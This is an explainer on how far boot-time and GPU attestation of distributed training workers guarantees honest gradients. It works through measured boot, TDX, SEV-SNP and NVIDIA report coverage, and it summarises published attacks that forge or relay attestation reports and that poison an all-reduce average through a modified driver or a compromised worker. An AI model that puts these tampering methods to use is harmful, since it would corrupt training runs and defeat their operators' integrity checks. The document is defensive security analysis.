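# What boot-time attestation of a training worker guarantees about the gradients it sends

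## How a worker produces a gradient, and what measured boot proves

In boot-time attestation, a computer gives a remote party cryptographic proof of the firmware and software it started with. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's general design, gives the example of a bank whose systems refuse to transact with a machine that is not known to be in a good state. The operator of a large AI training run can ask for the same proof from every participating machine. Each machine sends back a gradient, a list of numbers that gives how each of the model's parameters should change to lower the model's error. The proof covers the software at start-up, but the machine may compute the gradient days or weeks later. How much the proof guarantees about the gradient depends on how the machine produces it and what the proof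 contains.

### One training step

A neural network has many adjustable values, called parameters and usually written θ. A loss function measures how wrong the network's outputs are on given examples. The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss.

Data-parallel training divides this work among N workers, where a worker is one machine with its accelerators (usually GPUs). In the basic form every worker holds a full copy of θ. At each step worker i takes its own batch of examples, B_i, runs the training code on θ and B_i, and obtains g_i, the mean gradient over that batch. The workers then carry out an all-reduce, an exchange that sums their gradients and leaves each of them with the same total. Dividing by N gives the average, and every worker makes the same update:

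g = (1/N) Σ g_i, then θ ← θ − ηg

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The copies of θ start equal and receive the same g, so they stay equal.

A model with one parameter illustrates the arithmetic. It predicts y as θx, with squared error as the loss, so the gradient for one example is 2x(θx − y), and θ starts at 2. Worker 1 has the examples (x = 1, y = 3) and (x = 2, y = 6). Their gradients are −2 and −8, so g_1 = −5. Worker 2 has (x = 1, y = 4) and (x = 3, y = 9), with gradients −4 and −18, so g_2 = −11. The average is −8, and with η = 0.05 both workers move θ from 2 to 2.4. A single machine would get the same gradient from all four examples, (−2 − 8 − 4 − 18)/4 = −8. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that this is because the loss is itself an average, and the gradient of an average of averages is the average of the gradients.

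*Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (Mehta, 2026) turns this equality into a requirement called gradient integrity. The gradient that updates the model must equal the mean over every example in the combined batch. The requirement also covers systems that split θ across machines to save memory. Ordinary mistakes can violate it without any attacker, as when a worker's examples go missing, two workers process the same example, or the code divides by the wrong batch size.

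Nobody checks gradients by reading their values, because there are too many. A model with one billion parameters, small by current standards, requires an all-reduce over 4 GB of gradients at every step, according to *The Big Send-off* (2025).

### What one worker can do to the average

Suppose N = 1,000 and, for simplicity, that every honest worker computes the same gradient g. If one worker sends g + 1,000δ, the sum is 1,000g + 1,000δ and the average is g + δ. Dividing by N gives no protection because the worker has already multiplied δ by N. In the one-parameter model, where g = −8, a worker can change the average to +8 by choosing δ = 16 and sending −8 + 16,000 = 15,992. All 1,000 workers then move θ from 2 to 1.6 instead of 2.4. Their copies of the model still match, so comparing them reveals nothing wrong.

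*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves the general version. If the update rule is a weighted sum of the workers' gradients with non-zero weights, one worker with access to the others' gradients can make the result equal any vector. Without that access, the worker cannot set the exact result, but it can still shift it by δ.

All this assumes no clipping or filtering, both of which help. If each worker's contribution were capped at a size of 10 before the sum, the bad worker could move the average only from −8 to −7.982, though it could do so again at every step. Capping the average after the sum is much weaker, because it shortens the update without changing the direction the bad worker gave it. Blanchard and colleagues propose a filter, Krum, that picks the gradient closest to its nearest neighbours. They prove that it tolerates f bad workers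 if 2f + 2 < N and the honest gradients do not scatter too widely. But Krum needs all N gradients to arrive separately at a reliable server, whereas an all-reduce delivers only their total. Krum's computation also grows with N² times the number of parameters, which for 1,000 workers and a billion parameters is on the order of 10^15 operations per step.

Filters of this kind accept a gradient because it resembles the others, so they can accept one that is wrong. Attestation instead checks the machine that produced the gradient.

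### Measured boot

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same value, changing one bit gives an unrelated value, and nobody knows a practical way to build a file that hashes to a chosen value. Before using a piece of code or data, the machine hashes it and records the hash, called a measurement, in protected hardware.

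Computers start in stages. On a typical server the firmware runs first and starts a loader, the loader starts the operating-system kernel, and the kernel starts everything else, the "userland" software. In a measured boot each stage measures the next one before running it. The record goes into a register in protected hardware, often a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that has between eight and 24 such registers. Software cannot write a value of its choice into one of them. It can only extend the register, by this rule:

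new = H(old || measurement)

H is the hash function and || joins two values end to end. Arthur and Challener point out in *Platform Configuration Registers* that software cannot remove a measurement, because the hash is one-way. A register holds one hash, no matter how many measurements have gone into it.

Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example replaces H with a toy rule: multiply the old value by 31, add the measurement, and keep the last three digits. The approved firmware, loader, kernel and userland have the measurements 412, 87, 655 and 530, and an attacker's altered loader has the measurement 503.

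| Stage | Measurement | Register, approved chain | Register, altered loader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reset | none | 0 | 0 |
| Firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Loader | 87 (altered: 503) | 859 | 275 |
| Kernel | 655 | 284 | 180 |
| Userland | 530 | 334 | 110 |

Changing one stage moves the final value from 334 to 110, although the other three measurements are the same. The final value also depends on the order of measurement. If the kernel were measured before the loader, the approved components would give 574.

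The loader's row shows why each stage is measured *before* it runs. The firmware put 503 into the register before any of the attacker's code ran. From then on the altered loader controls the machine, so it can start a malicious kernel and still extend the register with 655, the measurement of the approved kernel. The later entries therefore can't be trusted, but the loader cannot remove its own entry.

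The toy rule is easier to defeat than SHA-256. With the toy rule, an attacker stuck at 180 could extend the register with 754 instead of 530 and reach 334, the approved value. No known method finds such a value with SHA-256, and the scheme depends on that. For the same reason, *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, by Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, advises against the older TPM 1.2, which offers only SHA-1, a hash function for which researchers have found collisions (two inputs with the same hash).

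The replay works the same way on real machines. The firmware company 3mdeb (2020) published a script that starts from an all-zero register, extends it with the hashes of the early launch code, the kernel and the initial file system, and produces the value the TPM reports. 3mdeb's engineers concluded that a match usually shows that the platform is "in a more or less known state".

Nothing measures the code that takes the first measurement in the chain, because no measuring code runs before it. The verifier must assume that this code and the hardware that stores the registers and signs their values behave correctly. Together they form the root of trust. Fedorkow and colleagues note that if the first measurement is false, none of the later ones can be trusted.

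### The exchange with the verifier

Register values are useful only if a remote party can trust them. The verifier, which decides whether to accept the machine, first sends a nonce, a random number used once. The TPM signs the nonce together with the current register values, using an attestation key that never leaves the chip. The machine then sends the verifier this signed attestation report, called a "quote" in TPM documents, and a log that lists every measurement in order.

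Fedorkow and colleagues list the checks the verifier then makes. The signature must be valid, and a manufacturer's certificate must show that the key belongs to the expected device. The nonce must be the one the verifier sent, so that the machine can't replay an old report. Running the log through the register rule must give exactly the signed values. The log itself needs no signature because any edit to it would break this match. The log entries must also agree with the reference values, which are the measurements the verifier expects from approved components. Finally, the answer must arrive quickly enough to count as fresh.

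The supplier can publish one correct register value per software release for the early boot stages, because the same components always load in the same order. Once the operating system is running, programs start in an order that varies from boot to boot, so there is no single correct value and the verifier has to check the log entry by entry, sometimes for thousands of files.

A report that passes every check supports the claim that a device holding this key has, since its last reset, recorded these components in this order, and that each of them matches something the verifier approves. Fedorkow and colleagues describe the aim as assurance that software and configuration were "authentic and unmodified when the device started". That assurance covers only startup, which is an important limit for a machine that then trains for a month.

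### Confidential VMs

Much training takes place on rented machines, where the customer's software runs in a virtual machine (VM) on top of the cloud provider's software, called the host. The host can read and alter the memory of an ordinary VM. In a confidential VM, the processor protects the memory from the host. The processor also measures the VM's initial contents at launch and signs a report of the measurements, so the customer doesn't have to trust the provider about what is running. The nonce, signature and reference values serve the same purposes as they do with a TPM, but the components measured vary by product.

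Some accelerators now offer a comparable protected mode, generally called a trusted execution environment (TEE). *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) examines the overhead of this mode in the kind of training described above. The mode protects against the host, but a flaw in the customer's own software inside the confidential VM is as exploitable as it would be anywhere else.

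### Six conditions for the intended gradient

A gradient is the intended one if it equals, up to rounding, what the approved training code computes from the run's current θ and the batch meant for that worker. A receiver cannot establish this from the gradient's values alone. A received gradient is the intended one only if six conditions all hold.

1. The report is genuine. Anyone who extracts the attestation key, or corrupts the factory process that installs it, can sign whatever register values the verifier hopes to see. In Alexander, Petz and colleagues, in *Predictable and Scalable Remote Attestation*, where a second key signs evidence gathered after boot, the warning is the same: its compromise invalidates every attestation result.

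2. The gradient came from the machine in the report. Report and gradient are separate messages. A compromised machine can obtain a genuine report from a clean one and pass it on as its own, an attack that Fedorkow and colleagues treat at length. Even without that trick, a valid report does nothing by itself to tie a later message to the machine that the verifier checked.

3. The machine is still in the measured state. Bratus, D'Cunha and colleagues, in *TOCTOU, Traps, and Trusted Computing*, stress that a register reflects code as it was at the moment of measurement, and that an attacker can change the code in memory afterwards. The nonce is no help here. It proves that the signature is recent, while the measurements under the signature may be weeks old.

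4. All the code that shapes the gradient was measured, and it is sound. Training depends on a great deal of software that loads after the kernel, and a boot chain may stop short of it. Moreover, a hash identifies a program without judging it. Approved code that divides by the wrong batch size matches its reference value on every boot. Fedorkow and colleagues leave it to the device's owner to determine that a package is the correct one for the task.

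5. The inputs are right. Correct code applied to the wrong examples gives a wrong gradient, and so does correct code applied to an outdated copy of θ, which Mehta lists among the ways that training copies fall out of agreement.

6. The arithmetic is right. Mehta's proof that distributed training matches training on one device assumes that identical inputs always give identical results. A faulty chip can break that assumption while every byte of software stays exactly as measured.

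One failure is enough to spoil a worker's gradient, and without a filter, that gradient spoils the update for all 1,000 workers. The following sections cover the conditions in this order.

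## What a GPU server's attestation reports cover

A worker whose GPUs run in confidential mode produces one attestation report from the CPU side and one from each GPU, which that GPU signs. Some of the code that shapes the gradient appears only in the CPU-side report, and some appears in none of them.

### The CPU side

An ordinary server keeps its boot record in a TPM, and an industry convention sets what each register is used for. Register 0 records the firmware and register 1 its settings. Register 2 records code from add-in cards that the CPU runs during start-up. Registers 4 and 5 record the loader and its configuration. Register 7 records the settings of Secure Boot, a firmware feature that, unlike measured boot, refuses to start code without an approved signature. On Linux servers that use the common GRUB loader, register 9 records the kernel and the initial file system. For a GPU,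 register 2 covers only the start-up code that the card supplies to the CPU. No TPM register records the firmware of the small processors inside the GPU.

Confidential VMs on Intel processors use Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a security firm's test of a TDX machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU on Google Cloud, lists the fields that a verifier needs:

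- MRSEAM is the measurement of the TDX module, the Intel software that isolates the VMs from the host.
- MRTD is the measurement of the VM's initial contents, typically its virtual firmware.
- RTMR0 to RTMR3 are four runtime measurement registers, which software extends in the same way as a TPM's.
- REPORTDATA is a 64-byte field that the VM's software fills as it likes, usually with the verifier's nonce or a hash.

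According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, the runtime registers hold measurements of everything in the boot chain after the firmware, and customers can extend RTMR3 with measurements of their own programs.

CENSUS tested whether an outsider could predict these values. Its engineers packed a kernel, initial file system and command line into one image, derived the expected measurements from the boot log, and compared them with the signed ones. RTMR1 matched exactly. They could also reproduce MRTD with a Google tool, although part of the firmware's source is not public. RTMR2 stayed at zero because the image started without a loader such as GRUB. A zero means that nothing extended the register, so an RTMR3 of zero gives a verifier no evidence about programs that started after the kernel.

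SEV-SNP, AMD's equivalent of TDX, has a single launch digest instead of these registers. While the host assembles the VM, a security processor on the AMD chip extends the digest with the contents, address and type of each memory page. The digest is final once the VM starts, and software inside the VM has no register to extend. How much the digest covers therefore depends on what the host loaded before launch. If the host loaded only firmware, swapping the kernel leaves the digest unchanged. But if the firmware contains the hashes of an approved kernel, initial file system and command line, and will boot only those, the digest covers all three indirectly.

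According to Google Cloud, AMD's hardware-signed report covers the hardware and firmware environment, while a virtual TPM covers the loader and the kernel. The virtual TPM is software that Google manages, so a customer who relies on it for the kernel measurement is trusting the cloud provider again, which a confidential VM was meant to avoid.

### The GPU's own report

None of these CPU-side measurements includes what runs on the GPU. NVIDIA has published little about how its GPUs start in confidential mode, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the process on an H100 by instrumenting the software that communicates with it. A small security processor on the GPU starts first. The NVIDIA kernel driver, which runs inside the confidential VM, then sends it firmware for another processor that manages the rest of the GPU. The GPU checks NVIDIA's signature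 on each piece of firmware before running it. NVIDIA ships this firmware with the driver so that updating it does not require rewriting the chips on the card.

The signed report contains 64 records, each with a hash of some component or configuration, and a separate block that gives the firmware and driver versions. NVIDIA selected these components because measuring every register and all of the GPU's memory would be impractical. The report and its certificates cover five things that matter here:

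- Identity. NVIDIA burns a unique key into each GPU at manufacture and issues a certificate for it. The GPU derives the key that signs its reports from this secret and from measurements of its firmware.
- Fuses. These are one-time hardware settings that NVIDIA fixes at the factory.
- The VBIOS, which is the firmware stored on the card itself.
- The firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU at start-up.
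- Security settings, including whether confidential mode is on.

The setting for confidential mode is stored in a memory chip on the card and takes effect at the next reset. The host can change it, and a signature check on the firmware would not reveal the change. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason why a GPU needs attestation as well as signed firmware. CENSUS found, however, that the attestation report does not show whether software in the VM has switched the GPU to "ready", which it must do after each reboot before the GPU will accept work.

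To check the records, the verifier uses the two version numbers in the report to download two files of reference values from NVIDIA, one for the VBIOS and one for the driver. It then compares the hashes in the records with those values.

### The modified driver that passed

The name of the "driver" file is misleading. A developer asked about it in an NVIDIA forum thread titled *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* (A RIM, or reference integrity manifest, is NVIDIA's term for a file of reference values.) The developer had assumed that the file held hashes of NVIDIA's kernel modules, the driver code that runs inside the operating-system kernel, but GPU verification still passed after the developer compiled and loaded a modified module.

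A reply explained the result: "NVIDIA Attestation does not check the kernel driver directly." The driver carries firmware for the GPU, and the GPU measures that firmware when it arrives but cannot inspect the driver itself. A modified driver that delivers the same signed firmware therefore produces the same hashes as the original.

The omission matters because a modified driver could falsify a gradient. Gu, Valdez and colleagues found that the driver negotiates the secret used to derive all the keys for traffic between the VM and the GPU. It also runs with full kernel privileges. Suppose the GPU correctly computes −5 as worker 1's gradient in the one-parameter model. A modified driver could change the number to 5 once it reaches the VM's memory, and every hash in the GPU's report would still be correct. Encrypting the link would not prevent this, because the driver holds the keys.

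So the CPU-side report has to cover the driver. CENSUS's set-up script, for example, installed the GPU drivers at first boot, so they were not part of the kernel image that RTMR1 covers. Red Hat's (2026) system for running containers (packaged applications) in confidential VMs instead places the NVIDIA driver in the initial file system that loads with the kernel. If the boot measurement includes that file system, any change to the driver changes the CPU-side value.

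Google Cloud recommends Secure Boot for the same purpose, since it allows only GPU drivers signed by the Linux distribution to load. That would stop a home-made module like the developer's. But a signature check is looser than a hash check, because it accepts any validly signed version of the driver, including old ones with known flaws. The verifier also needs evidence that Secure Boot was on, which again comes from the CPU side. For drivers that load from the main disk, CENSUS recommends Linux's tools for measuring or verifying files.

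A sound VM can check the GPU's report and refuse to use a bad GPU. But Gu, Valdez and colleagues conclude that any compromise of the VM undermines the GPU's protection too, even if the GPU is sound, because the VM holds the code and data before they reach the GPU and has full authority to configure the GPU.

### Why the report does not name the training program

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what a verifier learns about each GPU after the check. Most of the 31 entries in the current version record whether certificates and reference files passed their tests. The rest include the GPU model, a device identifier, the driver and VBIOS versions, the nonce, whether secure boot is on, whether debugging is on, and whether the measurements matched. No entry identifies the process that used the GPU, the model it trained or the program it ran.

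The GPU takes its measurements at startup, before the training program arrives, and later treats that program much like any other input. A training program launches many small GPU programs, for example to multiply two matrices. The VM encrypts each one and sends it to the GPU, which decrypts it, checks that nobody altered it on the way, and runs it. This check establishes that the program came from the VM, but the GPU does not compare the program with a list of approved ones or add its hash to the report. The model's parameters are just numbers in GPU memory. The VM's operating system manages processes, so the GPU would have to rely on the driver for a process's name.

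Red Hat's demonstration illustrates how little the GPU report depends on the workload. The test program adds two lists of 50,000 numbers on the GPU, and the attestation succeeds. If the same GPU were training a language model, correctly or not, none of the 31 entries would have to change.

Evidence about the workload must therefore come from the CPU side as well. On a TDX machine, software could hash the training container and extend RTMR3 with the result before starting the container. Red Hat's system can withhold the key needed to check or decrypt a container image until the CPU and GPU pass attestation. Both methods identify the container as it was at startup, but neither records which GPU programs it launches.

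### Joining the CPU and GPU reports

A verifier with two valid reports must also check that they belong together. One way to do this is to use a single nonce, n, for both. The VM puts n in the REPORTDATA field of its CPU report and passes n to the GPU, which includes it in its own signed report. If both signed reports contain n, both were produced for the same challenge.

This shows that the reports are fresh, but it does not show that the GPU is attached to the VM. Dishonest software in the VM could send n to a clean GPU in another building. A stronger method is for the VM to collect the GPU's report R first, and then to request a CPU report with (in the notation of the register rule)

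REPORTDATA = H(n || R)

The CPU's signature now prevents anyone from replacing the GPU report the VM presented with another one afterwards. The verifier still has to trust that the VM's software queried the GPU that will do the training, and it can trust this only if the CPU-side measurements show approved software, including the driver.

Existing systems connect the CPU and GPU evidence in different ways. Red Hat's software answers a single challenge with all the evidence, treating the CPU's as primary and the GPU's as additional. The CPU part of the resulting record lists the GPU evidence among its runtime data. NVIDIA's online service checks the GPU evidence, so the verifier must also trust that service.

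CENSUS had to build its own link between the CPU and GPU reports because Intel's combined service did not work on Google Cloud in April 2025. The CENSUS server put the client's nonce and a hash of the server's certificate into the CPU report. The client then requested the GPU result over a connection secured by that certificate. The GPU check used a second nonce, which the server generated itself. The two reports were therefore linked only through the certificate, and the client had to trust the measured server software to query the server's own GPU.

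Engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA are trying to standardise the combined result for TDX machines in Microsoft's cloud. Their draft, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), covers a confidential VM together with one or more GPUs. In the July 2026 version, trust is all-or-nothing, and a key holder should release secrets only after the verifier has established that all the components are bound together. This is the right default for a training run, because one bad GPU can spoil a worker's gradient.

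### What newer NVIDIA systems add

The H100 belongs to NVIDIA's Hopper generation, the one before Blackwell. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes claims with the same structure and content as Hopper's. Moving to Blackwell therefore does not close the gap around the driver or the training program.

The claims have become more detailed since NVIDIA introduced the current version in April 2025. One optional entry lists a GPU's physical connections to NVSwitches, the chips that link the GPUs within a server. NVIDIA's *Attestation* documentation describes a separate procedure for attesting the switches, and NVIDIA (2026) documents attestation for its network devices. Gradients pass through switches and network cards during an all-reduce, and a verifier that checks only the CPU and GPU reports has not verified those devices.

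Multi-GPU support is still uneven. NVIDIA's release notes for the Blackwell B200 describe a generally available mode in which each confidential VM gets one GPU, and in May 2026 Red Hat's system allowed only one confidential GPU per container. But Intel offers multi-GPU attestation for the H100 and the B200. An operator who wants to attest an eight-GPU worker as one unit has to check that their combination of hardware, driver and cloud supports it.

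NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises that the newest design, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends a single security domain beyond one server to a rack with 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them. Nertney and Gilson (2026), who work on attestation at NVIDIA, listed binding separate components into trusted subsystems among the challenges they had met, because an attacker could relay a report or substitute a part. A larger domain should make it harder to tamper with gradients as they pass between GPUs, but it does not by itself identify the code that computes them.

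### Approved code can still be wrong

A measurement identifies code but doesn't show whether it has the properties that the operator of a training run needs, such as keeping intruders out. NVIDIA describes GPU attestation as proof that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware, but authentic firmware can have bugs. Gu, Stephen and colleagues likewise note that a signature cannot guarantee that firmware is free of vulnerabilities or that NVIDIA has not revoked it. Attestation improves on a signature by letting the verifier require recent versions. However, a driver's hash stays the same when someone discovers a flaw in it, so a verifier that has approved the driver will keep accepting it until the hash is removed from the approved list.

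In their security study, Gu, Valdez and colleagues found that NVIDIA's driver left some of the bookkeeping for GPU commands unprotected in memory that the host could write to. They concluded that an attacker might use this to reorder, repeat or drop commands, but not to change their contents. They reported the weakness to NVIDIA. A machine with that driver would have correctly passed attestation, because it was running the approved code.

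A measurement mismatch also doesn't prove that a worker was attacked. Google Cloud warns that GPU attestation may fail because of a known problem that causes a mismatch in one measurement record. Fully stopping and restarting the VM works around it. An operator who treated every mismatch as an attack would exclude honest workers.

To infer a component's properties from its hash, a verifier needs to know which source code the hash corresponds to. CENSUS rebuilt the Intel component that signs TDX reports from source and got the same measurement as Intel's signed version, so outsiders can inspect the code behind that hash. At the time, CENSUS had no comparable way to rebuild the TDX module, so verifiers had to accept Intel's value for the module's measurement, MRSEAM. Most of NVIDIA's GPU firmware is closed source. Even with the full source, someone would still have to show that the code behaves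 correctly.

Researchers have proposed property-based attestation, in which a certifier examines a program and signs a statement that code with hash h has property P. The verifier then accepts any machine whose code has a certificate for P, without keeping a list of hashes. For a training worker, P could be "divides the summed gradient by the number of examples in the batch". An operator could then update the training code without sending new reference values to every verifier. Certification becomes the difficult step. Testing or proving that a program divides by the right number is realistic, but nobody can certify that a GPU driver has no exploitable flaw.

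In semantic attestation, the machine itself checks the program. The boot chain measures a trusted runtime, which loads the program, analyses or monitors its behaviour, and reports the result. This can work for a program that no certifier has seen, but the verifier must trust the runtime and learns only about the properties the runtime can check. Gu, Valdez and colleagues point to Honeycomb, a research system that validates GPU programs by analysing them as they load. The GPU reports described above contain no results from such checks.

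Some attestation results already resemble statements about a machine's properties. Red Hat's software grades a machine in eight categories, such as hardware, configuration and executables, and counts a grade from 2 to 31 as an endorsement. The grades typically come from comparing hashes with reference values, so a good grade for executables still means that the code is approved, not that it is correct. In Red Hat's published example, the CPU and GPU both receive endorsements for hardware, configuration and executables, while the file system and sourced data categories get a zero. For a training worker, those two categories would naturally cover the installed libraries and the training examples.

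The coverage of each component, with the usual gaps, is as follows.

| Component | What measures it | When | What stays out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firmware, loader and kernel of an ordinary server | Each boot stage, into TPM registers | During boot | GPU firmware; programs started later, unless the kernel measures them |
| TDX module | Intel's loader, into MRSEAM | When the host loads the module | A way for outsiders to rebuild it from source (as of April 2025) |
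| Virtual firmware of a TDX machine | TDX module, into MRTD | At VM launch | Everything that loads afterwards |
| Loader and kernel of a TDX machine | Boot software, into RTMR0 to RTMR2 | During boot | Drivers and programs installed later |
| Customer's programs on a TDX machine | The VM's own software, into RTMR3 | Whenever it chooses to | Anything it does not record |
| Initial memory of a SEV-SNP machine | AMD's security processor, into the launch digest | Before the VM starts | The kernel, unless the firmware contains its hash |
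| GPU fuses, VBIOS, driver-loaded firmware and settings | The GPU | As the GPU starts | The kernel driver, GPU programs and the model |
| NVIDIA kernel driver | CPU side only, through a measured file system or Secure Boot | During boot or when it loads | Drivers installed after boot without a further check |
| NVSwitches and network cards | Separate reports from each device | Depends on the device | The gradients that pass through them |
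| Training program, parameters θ and batch | Nothing by default | Not measured | All of it, unless the operator adds a measurement |

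## Tying a gradient to the machine that was attested

Measurements are useless if an attacker can forge the report that contains them, and researchers forged reports on current Intel and AMD servers in 2025 and 2026. Genuine reports are also limited, because other machines have usually added their own numbers to a gradient by the time it has crossed the network.

### Forged reports

Some forgers steal the attestation key, but a forger without it may still be able to corrupt the measurement that genuine hardware is about to sign.

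In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted keys from Intel servers whose attestation status was fully up to date. With those keys, they could sign TDX reports for software that ran without any protection. The attack requires physical access to a server and equipment that costs less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000.

The attackers presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, so they did not need to break the GPU. Putting a hash of the GPU's report into the CPU's report cannot prevent this once the CPU's key is stolen, because the thief can sign a CPU report containing the hash of any GPU report.

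Battering RAM, a 2025 attack, used even cheaper hardware, which KU Leuven priced at less than 50 euros. Intel acknowledged that Battering RAM and a similar attack, WireTap, could expose attestation keys for SGX, its older technology for protecting single programs. Both attacks applied to an older generation of Intel servers, and TEE.fail extended the approach to newer ones.

In *DDRop* (2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues launched a rogue VM on a TDX machine and, without extracting any keys, gave it the launch measurement of a legitimate VM. Intel's TDX module then issued a valid report containing the false measurement. The attack needs $159 in parts, one brief visit to the server, and control of the host's software.

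On AMD's SEV-SNP, an attacker may not need physical access to the machine. In *Fabricked*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) forged attestation reports using software alone. A later attack, *Mior* (2026), also forged reports, despite AMD's fix for Fabricked. Mior requires control of the server's virtualisation software and firmware, plus a device such as a graphics card, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The researchers tested it on a single recent-generation AMD chip, where a malicious VM's reports described a harmless VM.

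The vendors' replies depended mostly on whether the attacker needed physical access to the machine. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) kept such physical attacks out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave the same reason for planning no mitigations. Both companies responded similarly to DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. AMD has made at least one exception, in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, which offers fixes for a flaw that the company also considers out of scope.

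For Mior, which needs no physical access, AMD listed new firmware dated August 2026 and planned to send server makers a platform update in December. Such a fix helps a verifier only if the verifier can recognise unpatched machines. AMD designed its signing keys to depend on the firmware version, so that a machine with old firmware cannot sign as if it ran newer firmware, and the verifier can set a minimum version. No similar fix is expected for TEE.fail, because Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has ruled out changing the memory encryption of current processors with an update.

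How much this matters to a training run depends on who has physical access to the machines. In a guarded data centre, the physical attacks require an insider, tampering during delivery, or a government that compels access, all of which De Meulemeester and colleagues list. If a run accepts workers from strangers over the internet, each of them has physical access to their own machine, so attestation on these processors is weak evidence.

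Chuang and colleagues suggest checking where the hardware is located, or accepting only specific processors known to be in secure places. An operator with a fixed set of 1,000 workers can easily keep such a list. An attacker would then need a key from one of those 1,000, whereas without the list a key stolen from any up-to-date Intel server might be enough to join the run. The list doesn't help against DDRop on a listed machine, because the report comes from an approved processor.

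### Relayed reports

Even if nobody can forge a report, a compromised machine can borrow one. Suppose machine X is compromised and machine C is clean.

1. The verifier sends a nonce n to X.
2. X forwards n to C and asks for an attestation report.
3. C returns a genuine report that contains n and approved measurements.
4. X passes the report to the verifier, which accepts X as a worker.

The signature, nonce and measurements are all correct. X can now send any gradient it likes.

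The remedy is to put into the report a key that only the attested machine can use. When C starts, its measured software generates a key pair. Only the holder of the private key, sk, can produce signatures with it, and anyone who has the public key, pk, can check them. C's software then requests a report with

REPORTDATA = H(n || pk || R)

where R is the GPU's report. C sends pk and R along with its CPU report, and the verifier recomputes the hash. From then on the verifier accepts messages only over a connection whose set-up was signed with sk.

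If X forwards C's report with C's public key, it cannot complete the connection because it doesn't have sk. If X substitutes its own public key, the key's hash no longer matches the one in the report. X can still relay messages between C and the verifier, but then the verifier is communicating with C. X can delay or drop those messages, but it cannot alter them undetected.

All this depends on where the private key lives:

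- The approved software must generate sk inside the confidential VM after launch. If the key came from a disk image or from the host, other people could have a copy.
- The key must never leave the VM, whether in a backup, in a snapshot, or as a copy that several workers share for convenience. If 1,000 workers share one key, any of them can impersonate the others.
- C's software must put only its own public key into a report. If C runs a service that inserts whatever value a caller supplies, X can submit a hash made with its own public key and receive a genuine report for it.

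The key must also stay out of reach of anyone who breaks into C after boot, which measured boot cannot ensure.

This binding has failed in real protocols. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, in which researchers tested seven ways of tying attestation evidence to an encrypted connection. None stopped an attack in which a client verifies a legitimate server and then encrypts its data to a malicious one. The affected systems included the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp data privately.

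SC Media traces the flaw to a protocol that checks a server's software but not its location. As a precaution in training, the operator could record which processor and public key belong to worker 2. Worker 3 could then refuse data from any other key, even if the key's owner runs approved software. This might not stop every attack Sardar's group found. The Internet Engineering Task Force's working group on the subject is adding formal verification (mathematical proof that a protocol has the intended properties) to its standards.

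An identity service can check attestation reports so that workers don't all have to check each other's. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that issues and renews credentials only for machines that currently pass attestation. In a training run, the service could check all 1,000 reports and give each worker a short-lived certificate for its public key. Spina and colleagues caution that such a service complements the binding between report and connection but cannot replace it.

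### Why a signature does not survive ring all-reduce

Worker i can sign its gradient g_i with a key tied to its report. That would be enough if every worker sent its gradient to one server, which could check all N signatures before adding the gradients. In an all-reduce, however, the workers add the gradients themselves.

Ring all-reduce is a widely used method for summing gradients across workers. The N workers form a circle, and each sends data only to the next one. Each worker cuts its gradient into N pieces. For each piece, one worker sends its numbers to the next, which adds its own and forwards the partial sum. After N − 1 transfers, one worker has the total for that piece, and another N − 1 transfers carry the total to the other workers. Each piece starts at a different worker, so all the links are busy at once.

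With N workers, each worker sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the gradient per step. For a 4 GB gradient and 1,000 workers, that is just under 8 GB, and adding more workers barely changes that amount.

Take three workers and a model with three parameters, so that each piece is a single number. Call the pieces p, q and r. The workers' gradients are

g_1 = (−5, 2, 1), g_2 = (−11, 4, 3), g_3 = (−8, 6, 5)

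and their sum is (−24, 12, 9), which gives an average of (−8, 4, 3).

| Transfer | Worker 1 sends to 2 | Worker 2 sends to 3 | Worker 3 sends to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | p: −5 | q: 4 | r: 5 |
| 2 | r: 5 + 1 = 6 | p: −5 − 11 = −16 | q: 4 + 6 = 10 |
| 3 | q: total 12 | r: total 9 | p: total −24 |
| 4 | p: total −24 | q: total 12 | r: total 9 |

Worker 1 can sign its −5 for piece p, and worker 2 can check the signature. But worker 2 then sends −16, which that signature doesn't cover. Worker 3 receives a number that only worker 2 has signed, and cannot tell how worker 2 arrived at it.

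A compromised worker 2 could therefore send 32 instead of −16. Worker 3 would add −8 and get 24, and all three workers would use an average of +8 when the correct average is −8. Every signature would still be valid. Unless the workers also keep signed records of each step, nobody could tell afterwards whether worker 2 had computed its own gradient wrongly, altered worker 1's, or added them incorrectly.

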